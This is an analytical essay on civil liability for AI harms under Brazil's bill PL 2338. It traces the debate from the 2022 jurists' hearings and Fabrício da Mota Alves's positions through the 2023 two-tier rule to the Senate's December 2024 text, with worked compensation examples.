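# Fabrício da Mota Alves on civil liability for AI harms under Brazil's bill PL 2338

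## Alves, the Commission of Jurists and the liability law already in force

Fabrício da Mota Alves is a Brazilian lawyer who specialises in digital law and data protection. In 2022 he sat on the Commission of Jurists, a group of legal experts whom the Federal Senate appointed to draft a bill on artificial intelligence. The commission's draft became PL 2338/2023 (*projeto de lei*, or bill). It included articles on civil liability, the law on who must compensate a person for harm. If a driverless car hits a pedestrian, for example, liability rules determine whether the manufacturer, the software developer or the owner pays, and what the pedestrian has to prove.

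Alves advised the Senate and the Chamber of Deputies on legislation from August 2005 to January 2019, according to LinkedIn's *Fabricio da Mota Alves*, a profile from about April 2024. He became a partner at the law firm Serur Advogados in January 2021. That August, before the commission existed, he joined the National Data Protection Council, part of Brazil's data protection authority. He represents the Senate there, according to Serur Advogados' undated profile, *Fabricio da Mota Alves*. The profile also carries a headline about him taking office as president of the Consultative Council of Anatel, the telecommunications regulator.

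He also has a professional stake in legislation, as a practising lawyer in the field he helped to regulate. A brochure from Serur Advogados (2023) lists him as a key professional in a practice that deals with government relations, and mentions his seat on the commission. Since May 2021 he has coordinated a working group on data protection law for a parliamentary caucus devoted to the services sector. These roles don't show which side his clients would take in a liability dispute.

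### The rules in the two codes

Brazil had no statute on liability for AI in 2022, but courts could apply two general codes. The commission spent the morning of 13 May 2022 asking four specialists in civil law whether those codes were enough. The specialists were Anderson Schreiber of the State University of Rio de Janeiro, Caitlin Mulholland of the Pontifical Catholic University of Rio de Janeiro, Nelson Rosenvald of the Brazilian Institute of Civil Liability Studies, and Gisela Sampaio, who teaches at the State University and practises at the firm BMA Advogados. Their testimony appears in the minutes of the hearing, Senado Federal's *Ata da 5ª Reunião, Ordinária, da Comissão de Juristas* (2022).

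Under the Civil Code of 2002, liability generally depends on fault. Article 186 provides that a person who violates another's right and causes damage, whether deliberately or through negligence or carelessness, commits an unlawful act. Article 927 requires that person to repair the damage. A claimant therefore has to show what the defendant did, that the defendant was at fault, that damage occurred, and that the conduct caused it.

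The sole paragraph of article 927 removes fault from that list in two situations: where a statute says so, and where the defendant's normal activity creates, by its nature, a risk to the rights of others. Under this strict liability, the claimant still has to prove damage and causation. Rosenvald read the paragraph broadly. He argued that it covers any activity that can cause many harms or grave ones, even if the activity is not dangerous in the everyday sense, and that an AI system that discriminates against people would qualify. Mulholland also wanted to rely on the paragraph, but conceded that courts have seldom applied it, although scholars have written about it extensively.

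The Consumer Defense Code of 1990 is more specific. Article 12 makes manufacturers, producers, builders and importers liable for damage from defective products, regardless of fault, and article 14 does the same for suppliers of services. A product or service is defective if it lacks the safety people can legitimately expect. Suppliers avoid liability if they prove that there was no defect, or that the consumer or a third party was exclusively to blame. A manufacturer can also avoid it by proving that it never put the product on the market. Under article 17, anyone injured in the accident counts as a consumer for this purpose, so the pedestrian in the driverless-car case need not have bought anything.

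The rules on independent professionals and on multiple suppliers also matter for AI. Under the fourth paragraph of article 14, independent professionals, such as doctors and lawyers, are liable only if they are at fault. Where several suppliers are responsible, their liability is joint and several, so the victim can make any one of them pay the whole sum. Idec (2022), a consumer association that wrote to the commission that June, read articles 12 and 14 as covering the entire supply chain, including the developers of software and algorithms. It also pointed to article 6, which provides for shifting the burden of proof in the consumer's favour.

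### Where AI strains these rules

The first difficulty is that a fault rule requires the victim to identify a careless act in the making or running of a system she cannot inspect. Mulholland considered that burden excessive. Idec added that a failure may come from poor data, weak security or the learning process itself, while the developers hold most of the information needed to identify the cause.

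Strict liability relieves the victim of proving fault, but the victim must still prove causation. Mulholland told the commission that causation would be the hardest element of an AI case, and Sampaio agreed, since a human decision and a machine's output will often contribute to the same harm. Clara Iglesias Keller, a member of the commission, said that the effects of digital technologies are hard to measure, so a claimant may struggle to prove that damage occurred at all. Rosenvald proposed collective litigation, citing a suit by public prosecutors in Rio de Janeiro over prices and access that varied with the customer's location, in which the need for an explanation conflicted with the company's trade secrets. He thought a collective action was more likely than an individual one to overcome such obstacles.

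At an earlier hearing, on 29 April, Gustavo Xavier de Camargo spoke for P&D Brasil, an association of technology manufacturers. In Senado Federal's *Ata da 3ª Reunião, Ordinária, da Comissão de Juristas* (2022), he described applications that may contain dozens of AI systems from different suppliers, some of them startups with a small part in the whole. He wanted regulators to weigh each supplier's share when they impose sanctions. Under joint and several liability, by contrast, the victim can collect compensation from whichever company she can reach, and the companies argue about their shares afterwards. Rosenvald defended strict liability because it postpones the argument about fault until the suppliers sue one another. This spares the victim an investigation, but a small supplier may have to pay first and recover the money later.

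The Consumer Defense Code may not cover harm from a system that worked as designed. Rosenvald pointed out that the code does not require fault but still requires a defect, whereas the risk clause of the Civil Code can apply even if nothing was wrong with the activity. A supplier could argue that its robot was performing its task normally and that the harm came from the machine's own unpredictable behaviour. If a judge accepts that there was no defect, the consumer loses under the code, even though its liability regime is commonly called strict.

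Rosenvald proposed closing this gap by widening what counts as a defect. A system without an emergency shutdown would be defective in design, and a developer would have to keep updating its software for as long as the technology stayed on the market. Mulholland went further and said that a system is defective if nobody can explain its decisions, although she left open how much opacity is reasonable. Both were suggesting how judges should read the code, and neither speaker cited a judgment that had adopted these suggestions.

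### PL 21/2020 and the jurists' objections

The commission's task was to prepare a substitute for three existing bills. The Chamber of Deputies had passed the most advanced of these, PL 21/2020, in 2021. Article 6 of that bill included a guideline that future rules on AI should base the liability of developers and operators of AI systems on fault, unless otherwise provided.

The guideline had exceptions. Mulholland noted that the bill referred consumer cases to the Consumer Defense Code, and Rosenvald noted that it kept strict liability for the state, which article 37 of the Constitution requires anyway. Idec called fault-based liability for public bodies flagrantly unconstitutional and warned of unprecedented harm to consumers, but these objections are weaker if, as the two professors said, the bill exempted both areas. The guideline mattered mainly for other claims, such as those between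 businesses, and for how it might influence judges deciding whether AI is a risky activity under article 927.

Schreiber criticized the guideline as poor legislative technique. He said an ordinary statute that only states a preference achieves little, because a later ordinary statute would have to specify the rule anyway and would make the statement redundant. He also argued that if Brazilian law preferred any liability rule for new and risky technologies, it was strict liability. Rosenvald added that the guideline did not settle what "fault-based" meant. It might require proof of carelessness or only of the breach of an objective duty, and it might allow presumed fault, which the defendant must disprove. The data protection committee of the Rio de Janeiro bar, whose opinion Idec quoted, asked why the law should protect people less from AI than from other human activities.

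### What the four specialists recommended

Danilo Doneda, who moderated the liability panel with Filipe Medon, asked whether the new bill should deal with civil liability at all. None of the four speakers wanted it to, and their reasons overlapped, though their recommendations differed. Schreiber answered "de jeito nenhum" (no way), Mulholland said it would be harmful, and Sampaio thought it reckless. Rosenvald declined to support the Chamber's text and wanted the debate to mature.

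Schreiber regards AI as an instrument, like a medical technique, and argues that the activity that uses it should determine the liability regime. He sees no gap in the existing codes. He thinks new rules would help only if they were very specific, and that adding such specific rules to a bill of general principles would turn it into a bill about liability.

Mulholland preferred strict liability under the risk clause as the general rule, with fault required only in exceptional cases, as it already is for independent professionals. She argued this partly because systems that process data on a mass scale tend to injure groups, and Brazilian law already applies strict liability to collective damage. She also favoured compulsory insurance and compensation funds, financed by those who profit from AI.

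Rosenvald wanted liability to start with compensation but extend beyond it. Before any harm occurred, developers would have duties about how they train a system and reduce its risks, and they would have to justify their choices to a supervisor. Courts would keep strict liability but treat exceptionally diligent companies more favourably. He also drew analogies from the Civil Code. An employer is liable for an assistant's wrongful act even when the employer is not at fault, so a hospital could likewise be liable for a surgical robot that behaves unpredictably despite the hospital's care.

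Sampaio tested the idea of a single liability regime on two cases. In one, the owner of a fully autonomous car rides as a passenger. In the other, a medical application recommends a treatment and the doctor decides. If forced to choose one rule for the companies behind both products, she would choose strict liability. For the users, she thought a court would probably hold the car's owner strictly liable, because the Superior Court of Justice already holds owners of ordinary vehicles liable for drivers to whom they lend them. The doctor would be liable only for fault, and could not escape liability by blaming the application. The outcome in the car case might also depend on the degree of autonomy, a missed software update or the identity of the victim. An application that recommends films hardly belongs in the same category as either product. She could imagine a law on autonomous vehicles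 that distinguished their levels of autonomy, but recognised that one law per sector would produce a patchwork.

Medon asked about grading liability by risk, an idea under discussion in Europe. Mulholland described a scheme with strict liability for high-risk systems and presumed fault for medium-risk ones. She and Sampaio found it interesting but premature for Brazil. Rosenvald was more receptive, suggesting that a list of high-risk activities, open to revision as the technology changed, could accompany the risk clause and limit judges' discretion. Camargo had already asked for liability rules that followed risk categories, citing a 2020 European Parliament resolution. The commission eventually adopted this approach in the 2023 bill's two-tier rule, although Keller had said during the hearing that it was already clear such rules should be left out.

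Medon also asked whether strict liability chills innovation. Mulholland recalled that people had predicted the same of the Consumer Defense Code in 1990, yet production technology kept developing. She argued that strict liability lets companies know their risks in advance, and that they can still defeat a claim by disproving causation. Her comparison shows that the code did not stop innovation, but not that it had no drawbacks. Fornasier (2022), in *Questões fundamentais acerca da responsabilidade civil da inteligência artificial*, started from the less optimistic hypothesis that applying either rule alone to every use of AI could leave some harms without a responsible party or discourage innovation.

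The panel was skewed because all four speakers were specialists in civil liability. Sampaio said that twenty such specialists would have told the commission much the same thing, but that someone who worked on a particular sector might not have.

### What Alves said in 2022

Alves did not speak during the liability panel. He moderated the next one, on oversight bodies, with Frederico Quadros D'Almeida, and told the guests it was among the panels he had worked hardest to arrange. In his questions about sanctions, he asked whether the law should define infringements precisely or leave the detail to an authority, and which public body a proposed AI council should belong to. Rony Vainzof, who represented the commerce federation Fecomercio, replied that the existing sectoral penalties should apply and that the courts should handle civil liability. Alves did not address the point about civil liability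 in his closing remarks.

In those remarks he criticised the Marco Civil da Internet, Brazil's 2014 framework law for the internet. He called it a magnificent law with a flawed system of sanctions, because it named no body to apply them and judges had concluded that they should do so themselves. He wanted legislators to name the enforcer in the AI law, and he was uneasy about giving courts the power to police companies.

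A partial search of the commission's 2022 minutes found no statement by Alves on who should compensate a victim of an AI system, or on whether that duty should depend on fault. His criticism of the Marco Civil doesn't show his view on either question, because it concerned state penalties. A person can want a regulator to impose such penalties while leaving compensation to the courts, with or without a requirement to prove fault.

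## The 2023 bill: strict liability for high risk, presumed fault for the rest

All four liability specialists had advised the Commission of Jurists to leave civil liability out of the bill. The commission nevertheless approved a draft on 1 December 2022 with a chapter on liability (articles 27 to 29), which set strict liability for the most dangerous systems and presumed fault for the others. According to Senado Federal's *Notas Taquigráficas* (2022), no member took up the chair's invitation to discuss the report before the vote. Laura Schertel Mendes, the law professor who served as rapporteur, said afterwards that the members had agreed on the text unanimously. Alves spoke only after the vote, to thank his colleagues and the senators who had backed the commission.

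Rodrigo Pacheco, then president of the Senate, introduced the draft as PL 2338 in May 2023. In *Projeto de Lei N° 2338, de 2023*, Pacheco (2023) presented it as the final text of the commission and listed Alves among the commission's 18 members.

### Who pays, and what the victim must prove

Article 27 begins by requiring any supplier or operator that causes damage to repair it in full, whatever the system's degree of autonomy. The damage can be financial or moral (such as distress or injury to a reputation), and it can affect one person or a group.

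A supplier develops or commissions an AI system to market it or use it in a service under its own name. An operator uses a system on its own behalf or for its own benefit. The definition excludes personal, non-professional use, so article 27 would not apply to a private owner riding in her own driverless car. A pedestrian hit by that car could sue the supplier under the bill, but would have to rely on the existing codes to sue the owner.

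The words about autonomy stop a company from arguing that the machine acted by itself. At a Senate hearing on 17 October 2023, Mendes explained the principle that responsibility must always fall on a person or a company, never on the system (Senado Federal, *Notas Taquigráficas*, 2023).

The first paragraph of article 27 makes suppliers and operators of high-risk and excessive-risk systems strictly liable, each "na medida de sua participação no dano" (to the extent of its share in the damage). Unlike the Consumer Defense Code, it does not require the victim to prove a defect, so it covers Rosenvald's case of the robot that causes harm while working as designed.

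For all other systems, the second paragraph presumes that whoever caused the damage was at fault and reverses the burden of proof in the victim's favour. The defendant can still avoid liability by proving that it took proper care. The English translation in Campos Thomaz Advogados' *Bill of Law No. 2.338/23* renders strict liability as being "objectively responsible" and presumed fault as presumed "guilt". The Portuguese terms are the ordinary ones for strict liability and fault, and do not refer to criminal guilt.

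It's unclear whether the bill reverses the burden of proof only for fault or also for causation, which the specialists had expected to be the hardest element to prove. The sentence is about fault, so the natural reading is that only fault is reversed, though a victim could argue that it covers causation too. But the reversal appears only in the paragraph on lower-risk systems. Under the broader reading, someone harmed by a translation tool would have an easier time with causation than someone harmed by a driverless car, which the commission is very unlikely to have intended.

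Under Article 28, whatever the system's risk, a company is not liable if it proves that it did not put the system into circulation, use it or profit from it. It is also not liable if it proves that the damage came exclusively from the victim or a third party, or from an external fortuitous event. Brazilian lawyers use that term for an unforeseeable event outside the risks of the defendant's own activity. A flood might qualify, but an unexpected output from the company's own software probably would not.

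### How a system gets its risk level

Which liability rule applies therefore depends on whether a system is "high-risk". Article 17 classifies 14 purposes as high-risk, including credit scoring, recruitment, biometric identification, health care, and driverless vehicles that could injure people. Mendes told the commission that the list was not merely illustrative, because companies needed to know in advance what counted as high risk. A public authority could add purposes after public consultation.

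The list classifies systems by purpose, so the same software can fall under either liability rule. At the October hearing, Bruno Bioni, another member of the commission, gave the example of a technology that could filter job applicants' CVs or run a website's chatbot. The CV filter would be subject to strict liability, and the chatbot would normally be subject to presumed fault.

The supplier makes the initial classification before the system goes on the market, and the authority can overrule it. Articles 27 to 29 don't specify which liability rule applies if the authority reclassifies a system, or adds its purpose to the list, after someone has been hurt. The company would presumably ask for the rule that matched the old classification. The victim of a wrongly classified system could reply that article 27 depends on what the system is, regardless of the supplier's assessment.

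The bill bans excessive-risk systems, such as those using subliminal techniques to make people act against their own health or safety. Strict liability for these systems therefore matters only when someone breaks the ban. A company that did so would also face at least a fine and a suspension of its activities, and under article 36 these penalties do not replace compensation.

The high-risk list also fits poorly with the Civil Code because it omits industrial robots. If a robot crushes a visiting contractor's hand, article 27 of the bill gives him presumed fault, whereas the code's clause on risky activities might give him strict liability. Article 29 expressly preserves the consumer code but does not mention the Civil Code. The contractor could invoke article 44, which preserves other rights under Brazilian law, but a court would have to decide whether those include a more favourable liability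 rule. If they do not, the bill could leave him worse off than he is under existing law.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical case, a private clinic uses a supplier's diagnostic tool, which misses a tumour, and the patient loses R$100,000. A court finds the supplier responsible for 70% of the damage because it trained the tool on poor data, and the clinic for 30% because its staff ignored a warning about the tool's limits. The tool is high-risk under article 17, which covers systems that assist diagnosis.

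| | Payment by share (article 27) | Joint and several liability (Consumer Defense Code) |
|---|---|---|
| Most the patient can claim from the supplier | R$70,000 | R$100,000 |
| Most the patient can claim from the clinic | R$30,000 | R$100,000 |
| Patient receives if both companies can pay | R$100,000 | R$100,000 |
| Patient receives if the supplier is bankrupt | R$30,000 | R$100,000 |
| Clinic's final cost if the supplier is bankrupt | R$30,000 | R$100,000 |

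If both companies are solvent, the supplier ends up paying R$70,000 and the clinic R$30,000 under either rule. Under article 27, however, the patient has to pursue both companies, and the court has to fix the percentages before she can collect everything. Under the consumer code, she can collect the full R$100,000 from the clinic, which then has to recover R$70,000 from the supplier. If the supplier has gone bankrupt, or is abroad and out of reach, the patient loses the R$70,000 under article 27, while the clinic loses it under the code.

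Payment by share is also hard to reconcile with the opening words of article 27, which require full repair. Still, the paragraph is about what each company owes for the damage, and its wording favours the reading used in the table. The conflict would disappear if the shares were read only as a rule for settling accounts between the companies, because the victim could then claim the full amount from either.

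The share rule would probably not apply to the patient in this example, because she is the clinic's consumer. Article 29 leaves consumer cases under the Consumer Defense Code. Mendes told the commission that the code's strict, joint and several liability would not change and that its rules would apply to every consumer relationship. So the right-hand column probably applies, provided the court finds a defect and treats both companies as suppliers of the service.

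But article 29 ends with the words "sem prejuízo da aplicação das demais normas desta Lei" (without prejudice to the other rules of this law). The patient's lawyer could cite them to claim both joint and several liability under the code and, under article 27, an exemption from having to prove a defect. The companies would reply, following Mendes's account, that only the code applies.

The same words create a problem when the defendant is a self-employed doctor, who is liable only for fault under the consumer code. The bill treats a doctor who uses the diagnostic tool in her practice as an operator of a high-risk system, which makes her strictly liable, like the tool's developer. Article 29 preserves her fault-based liability only if the code displaces article 27.

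Payment by share would matter more outside consumer law. A job applicant wrongly rejected by a screening tool is unlikely to count as a consumer of the employer or of the software company. Both would be strictly liable because recruitment is on the high-risk list, but she would have to collect each one's share separately. Under article 8, she could ask for an explanation of the decision, normally due within 15 days, including how much the system had contributed to it. That might help her divide blame between the employer and the software, but it would be much less useful for dividing blame between two software companies.

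A second invented case shows how presumed fault differs. A marketing agency uses an AI tool to translate a furniture maker's catalogue. The tool drops a digit from a price, and the furniture maker loses R$40,000 on orders it has to honour. Translation is not on the high-risk list. Assume that the furniture maker is not a consumer, because it bought the service for its business, and that the contract does not allocate the risk.

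The furniture maker proves the loss and shows that the wrong price caused it. The agency must then prove that it was careful, perhaps with records that it tested the tool and had an editor review the pages. The agency pays nothing if it persuades the judge, but it pays R$40,000 if the evidence is evenly balanced. Under an ordinary fault rule, the furniture maker would have lost on evenly balanced evidence. Under strict liability, the agency would have had to pay even if it proved that it was careful.

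### Why the commission chose two tiers

The commission briefly explained its approach to liability in the statement of reasons at the front of Senado Federal's *Relatório Final* (2022). It wrote that the whole draft graded its rules by risk and that the liability chapter followed the same pattern. Pacheco repeated the passage almost word for word in the justification for the bill. Elsewhere in the statement, the commission argued that the more harm a system could do to others, the more strictly it should be regulated.

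That is a good reason for demanding more tests and paperwork from the maker of a diagnostic tool than from the maker of a spam filter. It is a weaker reason for varying the standard of compensation, because a person who loses R$40,000 loses the same amount whether the system was low-risk or high-risk. The statement contains no separate defence of presumed fault or of payment by share.

These ideas may have come from the hearings, where Sergio Paulo Gallindo recommended what he called an "improper" form of fault-based liability, which he saw in Brazil's data protection law. Crisleine Yamaji agreed, and described it as fault with a possible reversal of the burden of proof. The commission limited it to low-risk systems, although Yamaji had wanted it to apply more widely.

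Although Rosenvald preferred strict liability, he also thought presumed fault could work where finding the failure required expert examination, according to Senado Federal's minutes of the May hearing. This reasoning fits AI quite well, because the company holds the records an expert would need. But it fits high-risk systems just as well, so it doesn't explain why the bill divides systems into tiers.

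Payment by share resembles what several speakers had asked for. Dora Kaufman wanted the law to separate the responsibilities of developers, suppliers, intermediate users and final users. Gustavo Camargo asked for each supplier's share to be weighed, but for penalties rather than compensation. A regulator can reasonably fine a small supplier less than a large one, but when a court divides compensation the same way, the victim bears the risk that one of the suppliers can't pay.

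Ivar Hartmann called strict liability alone the worst path because AI is inherently unpredictable. He proposed exempting companies from strict liability if they signed up to specific good practices and followed them. The commission adopted only part of this. Under article 30, joining a code of good practice counts in a company's favour when the authority sets penalties. Joining doesn't reduce what the company owes the victim of a high-risk system, although the maker of a lower-risk system could use it as evidence of care.

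In May 2022, Doneda said the commission still wanted to study whether to tie civil liability to risk categories. That month the commission set up five working groups, on concepts, rights and governance, risk categories, innovation, and supervision, but none specifically on liability. One of these groups may have discussed the liability rule carefully, but the published statement of reasons gives only the outcome.

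### Alves's speech of 17 October 2023

The October 2023 hearing is the best evidence of Alves's own view of the bill. A temporary Senate committee on AI invited five members of the Commission of Jurists to discuss their report for about ten minutes each. Alves spoke second, after Mendes, and addressed Senator Eduardo Gomes, who had helped create the commission.

He began by saying that PL 21/2020 and the 2023 bill were stages of one process, although people were treating them as rivals. In his account, Deputy Eduardo Bismarck wrote PL 21/2020 with the knowledge and interests of the time, the Chamber improved it through debate, and the commission improved the Chamber's text further. He accepted that the commission had not adopted every interest or view, and he thought choosing among them was primarily a job for the Senate and the Chamber.

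On civil liability, the commission came closer to reversing the earlier text than to gradually improving it. It replaced the guideline in favour of fault with its two tiers. Both texts treated consumer cases the same way, leaving them to the Consumer Defense Code.

Alves then said that the need to regulate AI was no longer in dispute. A large community of specialists, including people who develop the technology, had pointed out the risks, and Brazil's Chamber had already voted for a regulatory framework, so the open question was how to regulate. However, the text the Chamber approved was much lighter than PL 2338, and a deputy could have supported it while opposing nearly everything in PL 2338.

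Alves spent most of the speech defending the detail in the commission's text. Critics wanted a law of principles, and he replied that the text already had principles, foundations and guidelines. He thought principles alone were dangerous because of how Brazilian law is interpreted. Even when a statute is very clear, he said, its interpretation ends up following the social, economic and legal context, and Parliament has had to adjust to such readings in constitutional cases. He argued that a robust and comprehensive law gives society better tools for getting it applied, and that without one there would always be "uma margem de interpretação bastante perigosa" (a rather dangerous margin of interpretation). He also found it inconsistent that people complained about missing rules, on fake news for instance, and then complained when someone proposed clear ones.

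Adding more detail to the law may not restrain courts if they already depart from clear text. Alves seems to answer that detail at least gives people something definite to invoke, which fits his 2022 criticism of the Marco Civil da Internet.

He said that legal certainty underlay all his remarks, and that the great challenge was to combine it with room for innovation and for economic and technological development. He thought regulation could also help developers by giving them standards to build to, since each sector would otherwise set its own. He ended with the data protection law, on which he had worked as an adviser. He still had the documents that interest groups submitted in 2015 and 2018, and could see how much their technical arguments had matured. He expected arguments about AI to mature in the same way, and said that anyone who claimed to know already how to regulate it was badly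 mistaken.

Alves did not address articles 27 to 29 in the speech, or mention strict liability, presumed fault, payment by share or either code. A brief search for his other articles, interviews and talks from 2023 found none that discussed them. He joined the vote that approved the draft, which is evidence that he accepted the liability chapter as part of a package, but doesn't show why he did or whether he would have written it differently.

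Any link between the speech and liability is therefore an inference. His preference for definite rules fits articles 27 to 29 better than it fits a bare guideline like the one in PL 21/2020, but a precisely drafted fault rule would also satisfy it. By his standard, though he did not say so, the chapter needed more work because it left courts to decide what "share in the damage" meant for the victim and how the bill combined with the consumer code. That criticism would apply only to the 2023 text, because the Senate dropped the two tiers in December 2024.

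Juliano Maranhão, one of two colleagues who came closer to the subject that afternoon, described how large general-purpose models had split the market between companies that provide computing power and data, those that build or adapt models, and those that apply them. He said this could affect how the law defined suppliers, operators and users, but he did not think this was crucial and spent most of his time on investment. The split matters a good deal if each company pays only its share of the compensation, because the victim may then have to pursue more companies.

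Thiago Sombra raised the practical problem of telling these companies apart. As a possible addition to the bill, he suggested a proposal by the American legal scholar Frank Pasquale for watermarks and labels along the development chain. These would show where one developer's role ends and the next one's begins and, as far as possible, set the limits of each one's responsibility. As introduced, PL 2338 required documentation and automatic logs for high-risk systems, but no labels of this kind.

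## Industry's objections and the Senate's change of course in 2024

The October 2023 hearing was the first of a series held by the temporary Senate committee on AI. The committee's rapporteur, Senator Eduardo Gomes, was responsible for writing the text that senators would vote on. The bill the Senate approved in December 2024 no longer contained the two-tier liability rule. Companies had lobbied hard in the meantime, but few of their recorded arguments were about liability.

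The news outlet Brasil de Fato listed the National Confederation of Industry (CNI), Google and Meta among the bill's opponents shortly before the final committee vote. Another Brasil de Fato article blamed the failure of an earlier vote on lobbying by technology companies and the CNI, and on resistance from the right. A limited search found no statement by the CNI, Google or Meta on the liability articles, so their opposition to the bill is not evidence that they opposed strict liability in particular. The CNI concern that Gomes singled out in July 2024 was about industrial development. He agreed that Brazilian factories were turning into assemblers of foreign parts.

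### The objections and the replies

The Centre for Information Policy Leadership (CIPL) made the most detailed business-side critique of articles 27 to 29. CIPL is a think tank within the law firm Hunton Andrews Kurth, funded by the firm and more than 85 member companies. It praised the bill's risk-based approach but wanted liability to depend more on fault. Under its proposal, an operator that had acted reasonably and tried to reduce foreseeable risks would be liable only for harm caused by its own negligence. The strictest liability would apply only to operators that broke the AI law and caused harm.

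CIPL also suggested that a company in full compliance with a code of good practice should be presumed not negligent. For lower-risk systems, this would have reversed the commission's rule by requiring victims to prove that a compliant company had been negligent.

Idec (2024) asked Gomes for nearly the opposite in May. The consumer association wanted strict, joint and several liability for every AI system, whatever its risk. It repeated its 2022 point that developers hold most of the information about a failure, and argued that a fault rule gives companies less reason to monitor quality. It considered a reversed burden of proof insufficient. Idec's argument is strong against an ordinary fault rule but weaker against presumed fault, which requires the company to reconstruct what happened. Even then, a judge may struggle to tell whether the company's technical records show that it took care.

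Companies also argued that developers cannot control what others do with their systems. CIPL wanted to limit the liability of developers that could not have prevented harm by someone else, and warned that holding developers liable for every effect, however hard to foresee, could discourage investment. On 4 September 2024, Courtney Lang of the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a trade association based in Washington, said that the provider of a general-purpose model cannot always foresee each use, according to Senado Federal's *22ª* (2024), the transcript of the committee's 22nd meeting. She was talking about safety and transparency duties rather than compensation.

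The 2023 bill already partly met this objection by exempting a company if a third party was solely to blame. CIPL also asked for liability to follow each party's share of responsibility and its ability to reduce the harm, which is close to article 27's payment by share. But it pointed out that an operator often depends on the developer's information to assess a system's risks. If an operator has trouble seeing where the developer's responsibility ends, an injured patient will have much more trouble, which supports Idec's preference for joint and several liability.

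Another complaint was that the high-risk category was too broad. CIPL wanted companies to be able to show that a listed use was not high-risk in its particular context. Lang asked for clearer exceptions, such as one for systems that perform only a narrow procedural task. *Nota Técnica substituto PL 2.338/2023* (2024), from the technology think tank ITS Rio, went further and proposed replacing predefined risk categories with evidence-based grading of risks in each sector.

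None of these three presented the category's breadth as a problem of strict liability, but under article 27, narrowing the category would also have narrowed strict liability. Under CIPL's proposal, victims might also have had to litigate the system's risk level before knowing what they needed to prove.

Idec thought the high-risk category was becoming too narrow and objected that Gomes's April 2024 draft left out credit scoring, which it considered opaque and often discriminatory. In July, Gomes confirmed the exclusion of systems that assess a person's capacity to take on debt, following an amendment by the committee's president, Carlos Viana. A customer wrongly refused a loan could still seek compensation under the Consumer Defense Code, so the exclusion mattered less for compensation than for the duties that come with high-risk status.

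CIPL's main concern about costs was presumed fault for lower-risk systems. It feared the rule would significantly raise the cost of tools that were becoming hard to distinguish from other software. The bill defined AI to include systems based on "logic and knowledge representation", which CIPL thought could cover almost any program. This is one of CIPL's better points, because if two agencies misprice a catalogue, one using a translation tool and the other working by hand, it is not obvious why only the first should have to prove it was careful.

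CIPL added that treating every company in the chain alike would hurt small firms and open-source developers. ITS Rio cited a European estimate that high-risk uses absorb 4–5% of available investment, and argued that such costs encourage successful startups to sell themselves to large companies. However, that figure concerns the cost of regulation and is little guide to what a firm would pay in damages.

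The replies to the objection about cost were fairly general. Coalizão Direitos na Rede, a coalition of digital-rights groups, argued in its *Nota Técnica • Projeto de Lei N° 2338/2023* (2023) that regulation makes responsible use possible and so helps innovation. Alves had argued similarly in his October 2023 speech that rules give developers standards to build to. Neither reply addresses the cost to a small supplier of a large award for an accident it could not have prevented.

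The April draft exempted many systems based on open standards and formats from the whole law, and Idec warned that companies would adopt such formats to escape responsibility. Luis Fernando Prado, a lawyer who spoke after Lang in September, wanted an exception for open-source systems like the one in the European Union's AI Act. He also objected to holding companies responsible for errors during testing, when errors are expected and useful.

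Senators, more than companies, argued that existing law was enough. Marcos Pontes, the committee's vice-president, said that legislators who fear a new technology are tempted to fill an AI bill with matters already covered by the Civil Code and other laws. CIPL asked only that the bill avoid duplicating or contradicting existing statutes and make clear which law prevails.

Idec, too, believed that Brazilian law was already adequate, but for a different reason. It read the Civil Code's clause on risky activities as imposing strict liability for AI even outside consumer relations. So a bill that simply referred to the codes could appeal both to people who wanted less liability and to people who expected the courts to impose more.

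### From the April draft to the December vote

Gomes presented his first draft on 24 April 2024. The draft moved the liability rule to article 32 but kept the two tiers and payment by share, as the marked-up text in Idec's submission shows. His report of 18 June reviewed the history of the debate. Senado Federal's *Pauta da 17ª Reunião* (2024), which reproduces the report, records a warning from the federal audit court that excessive or premature regulation could harm innovation.

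After three more hearings, Gomes read out a set of revisions on 4 July. The session's transcript, Senado Federal's *20ª* (2024), shows that he rejected two amendments on civil liability, number 70 by Pontes and number 90 by Senator Laércio Oliveira. He said that the liability regime in the Marco Civil da Internet would remain in force as a special law, even though the AI bill did not mention it. He added that the matter was already under review in the reform of the Civil Code and at the Supreme Court. These reasons suggest that the amendments at least partly concerned internet companies' liability under the Marco Civil, but they don't address whether AI suppliers should be strictly liable.

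In the same session Gomes made the high-risk category depend on the probability and severity of harm and revised it to avoid classifying whole sectors as high-risk. The committee planned to vote on 9 July but did not hold its final vote until December.

He introduced another version on 28 November and went through its main features under 14 headings, according to the transcript, Senado Federal's *23ª* (2024). One heading was "responsibility and accountability", but it dealt with classifying systems as high-risk if they could facilitate abuse. He did not mention or explain the removal of the two tiers in either session. His July list of revisions doesn't include it either, so the change may date from the June report, though this is only an inference because the November list was a selection.

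The Senate approved the bill on 10 December. Senators were still submitting amendments that day, and the Senate's procedural record for Pacheco's bill lists amendments numbered up to at least 240. Much of the public attention was on copyright. Brasil de Fato's *Senado aprova PL da inteligência artificial* (2024) reported that singers and actors came to follow the vote.

### What the Senate text says

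Mulholland, one of the four specialists who testified in 2022, quotes the new liability articles in *A responsabilidade civil por danos em decorrência do desenvolvimento, aplicação e uso* (2026). Article 35 leaves consumer cases under the Consumer Defense Code, and Article 36 leaves other cases under the Civil Code and special legislation. In both, liability "permanece sujeita às regras" (remains subject to the rules) of the existing statutes.

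Unless another law settles the question, Article 36 then requires courts choosing a liability regime to consider the system's autonomy and level of risk, the kind of parties involved, and whether the law already has a liability regime for them. A high risk level is therefore a reason to apply strict liability, but no longer triggers it automatically. The article doesn't specify how much weight each factor carries, or even whether greater autonomy should make liability stricter, though that is the more natural reading.

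In the November version, Gomes also made the preliminary risk assessment a voluntary good practice, whereas the 2023 bill had required it before a system went on the market. This makes the judge's task harder, because a court may have to determine the risk level after the accident with no earlier classification to start from.

Under Article 37, "o juiz inverterá o ônus da prova quando a vítima for hipossuficiente" (the judge shall reverse the burden of proof when the victim is at a disadvantage). In Brazilian procedure, this disadvantage can be a lack of money or information. The judge must also reverse the burden if how the system works makes it excessively onerous for the victim to prove the requirements of civil liability.

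In this respect the Senate text is arguably better for victims than the 2023 bill. Article 37 applies at every risk level and refers to the requirements of liability in general, including causation as well as fault. But the victim first has to persuade the judge that one of the two conditions applies.

| Version | Article | Rule outside consumer law | Burden of proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 bill | 27 | Strict liability for high and excessive risk, by share; presumed fault for the rest | Reversed for lower-risk systems |
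| April 2024 draft | 32 | Same two tiers | Same |
| Senate text, December 2024 | 36 and 37 | Civil Code and special laws; autonomy, risk and the parties guide the choice | Reversed if the victim is at a disadvantage or proof is too onerous |

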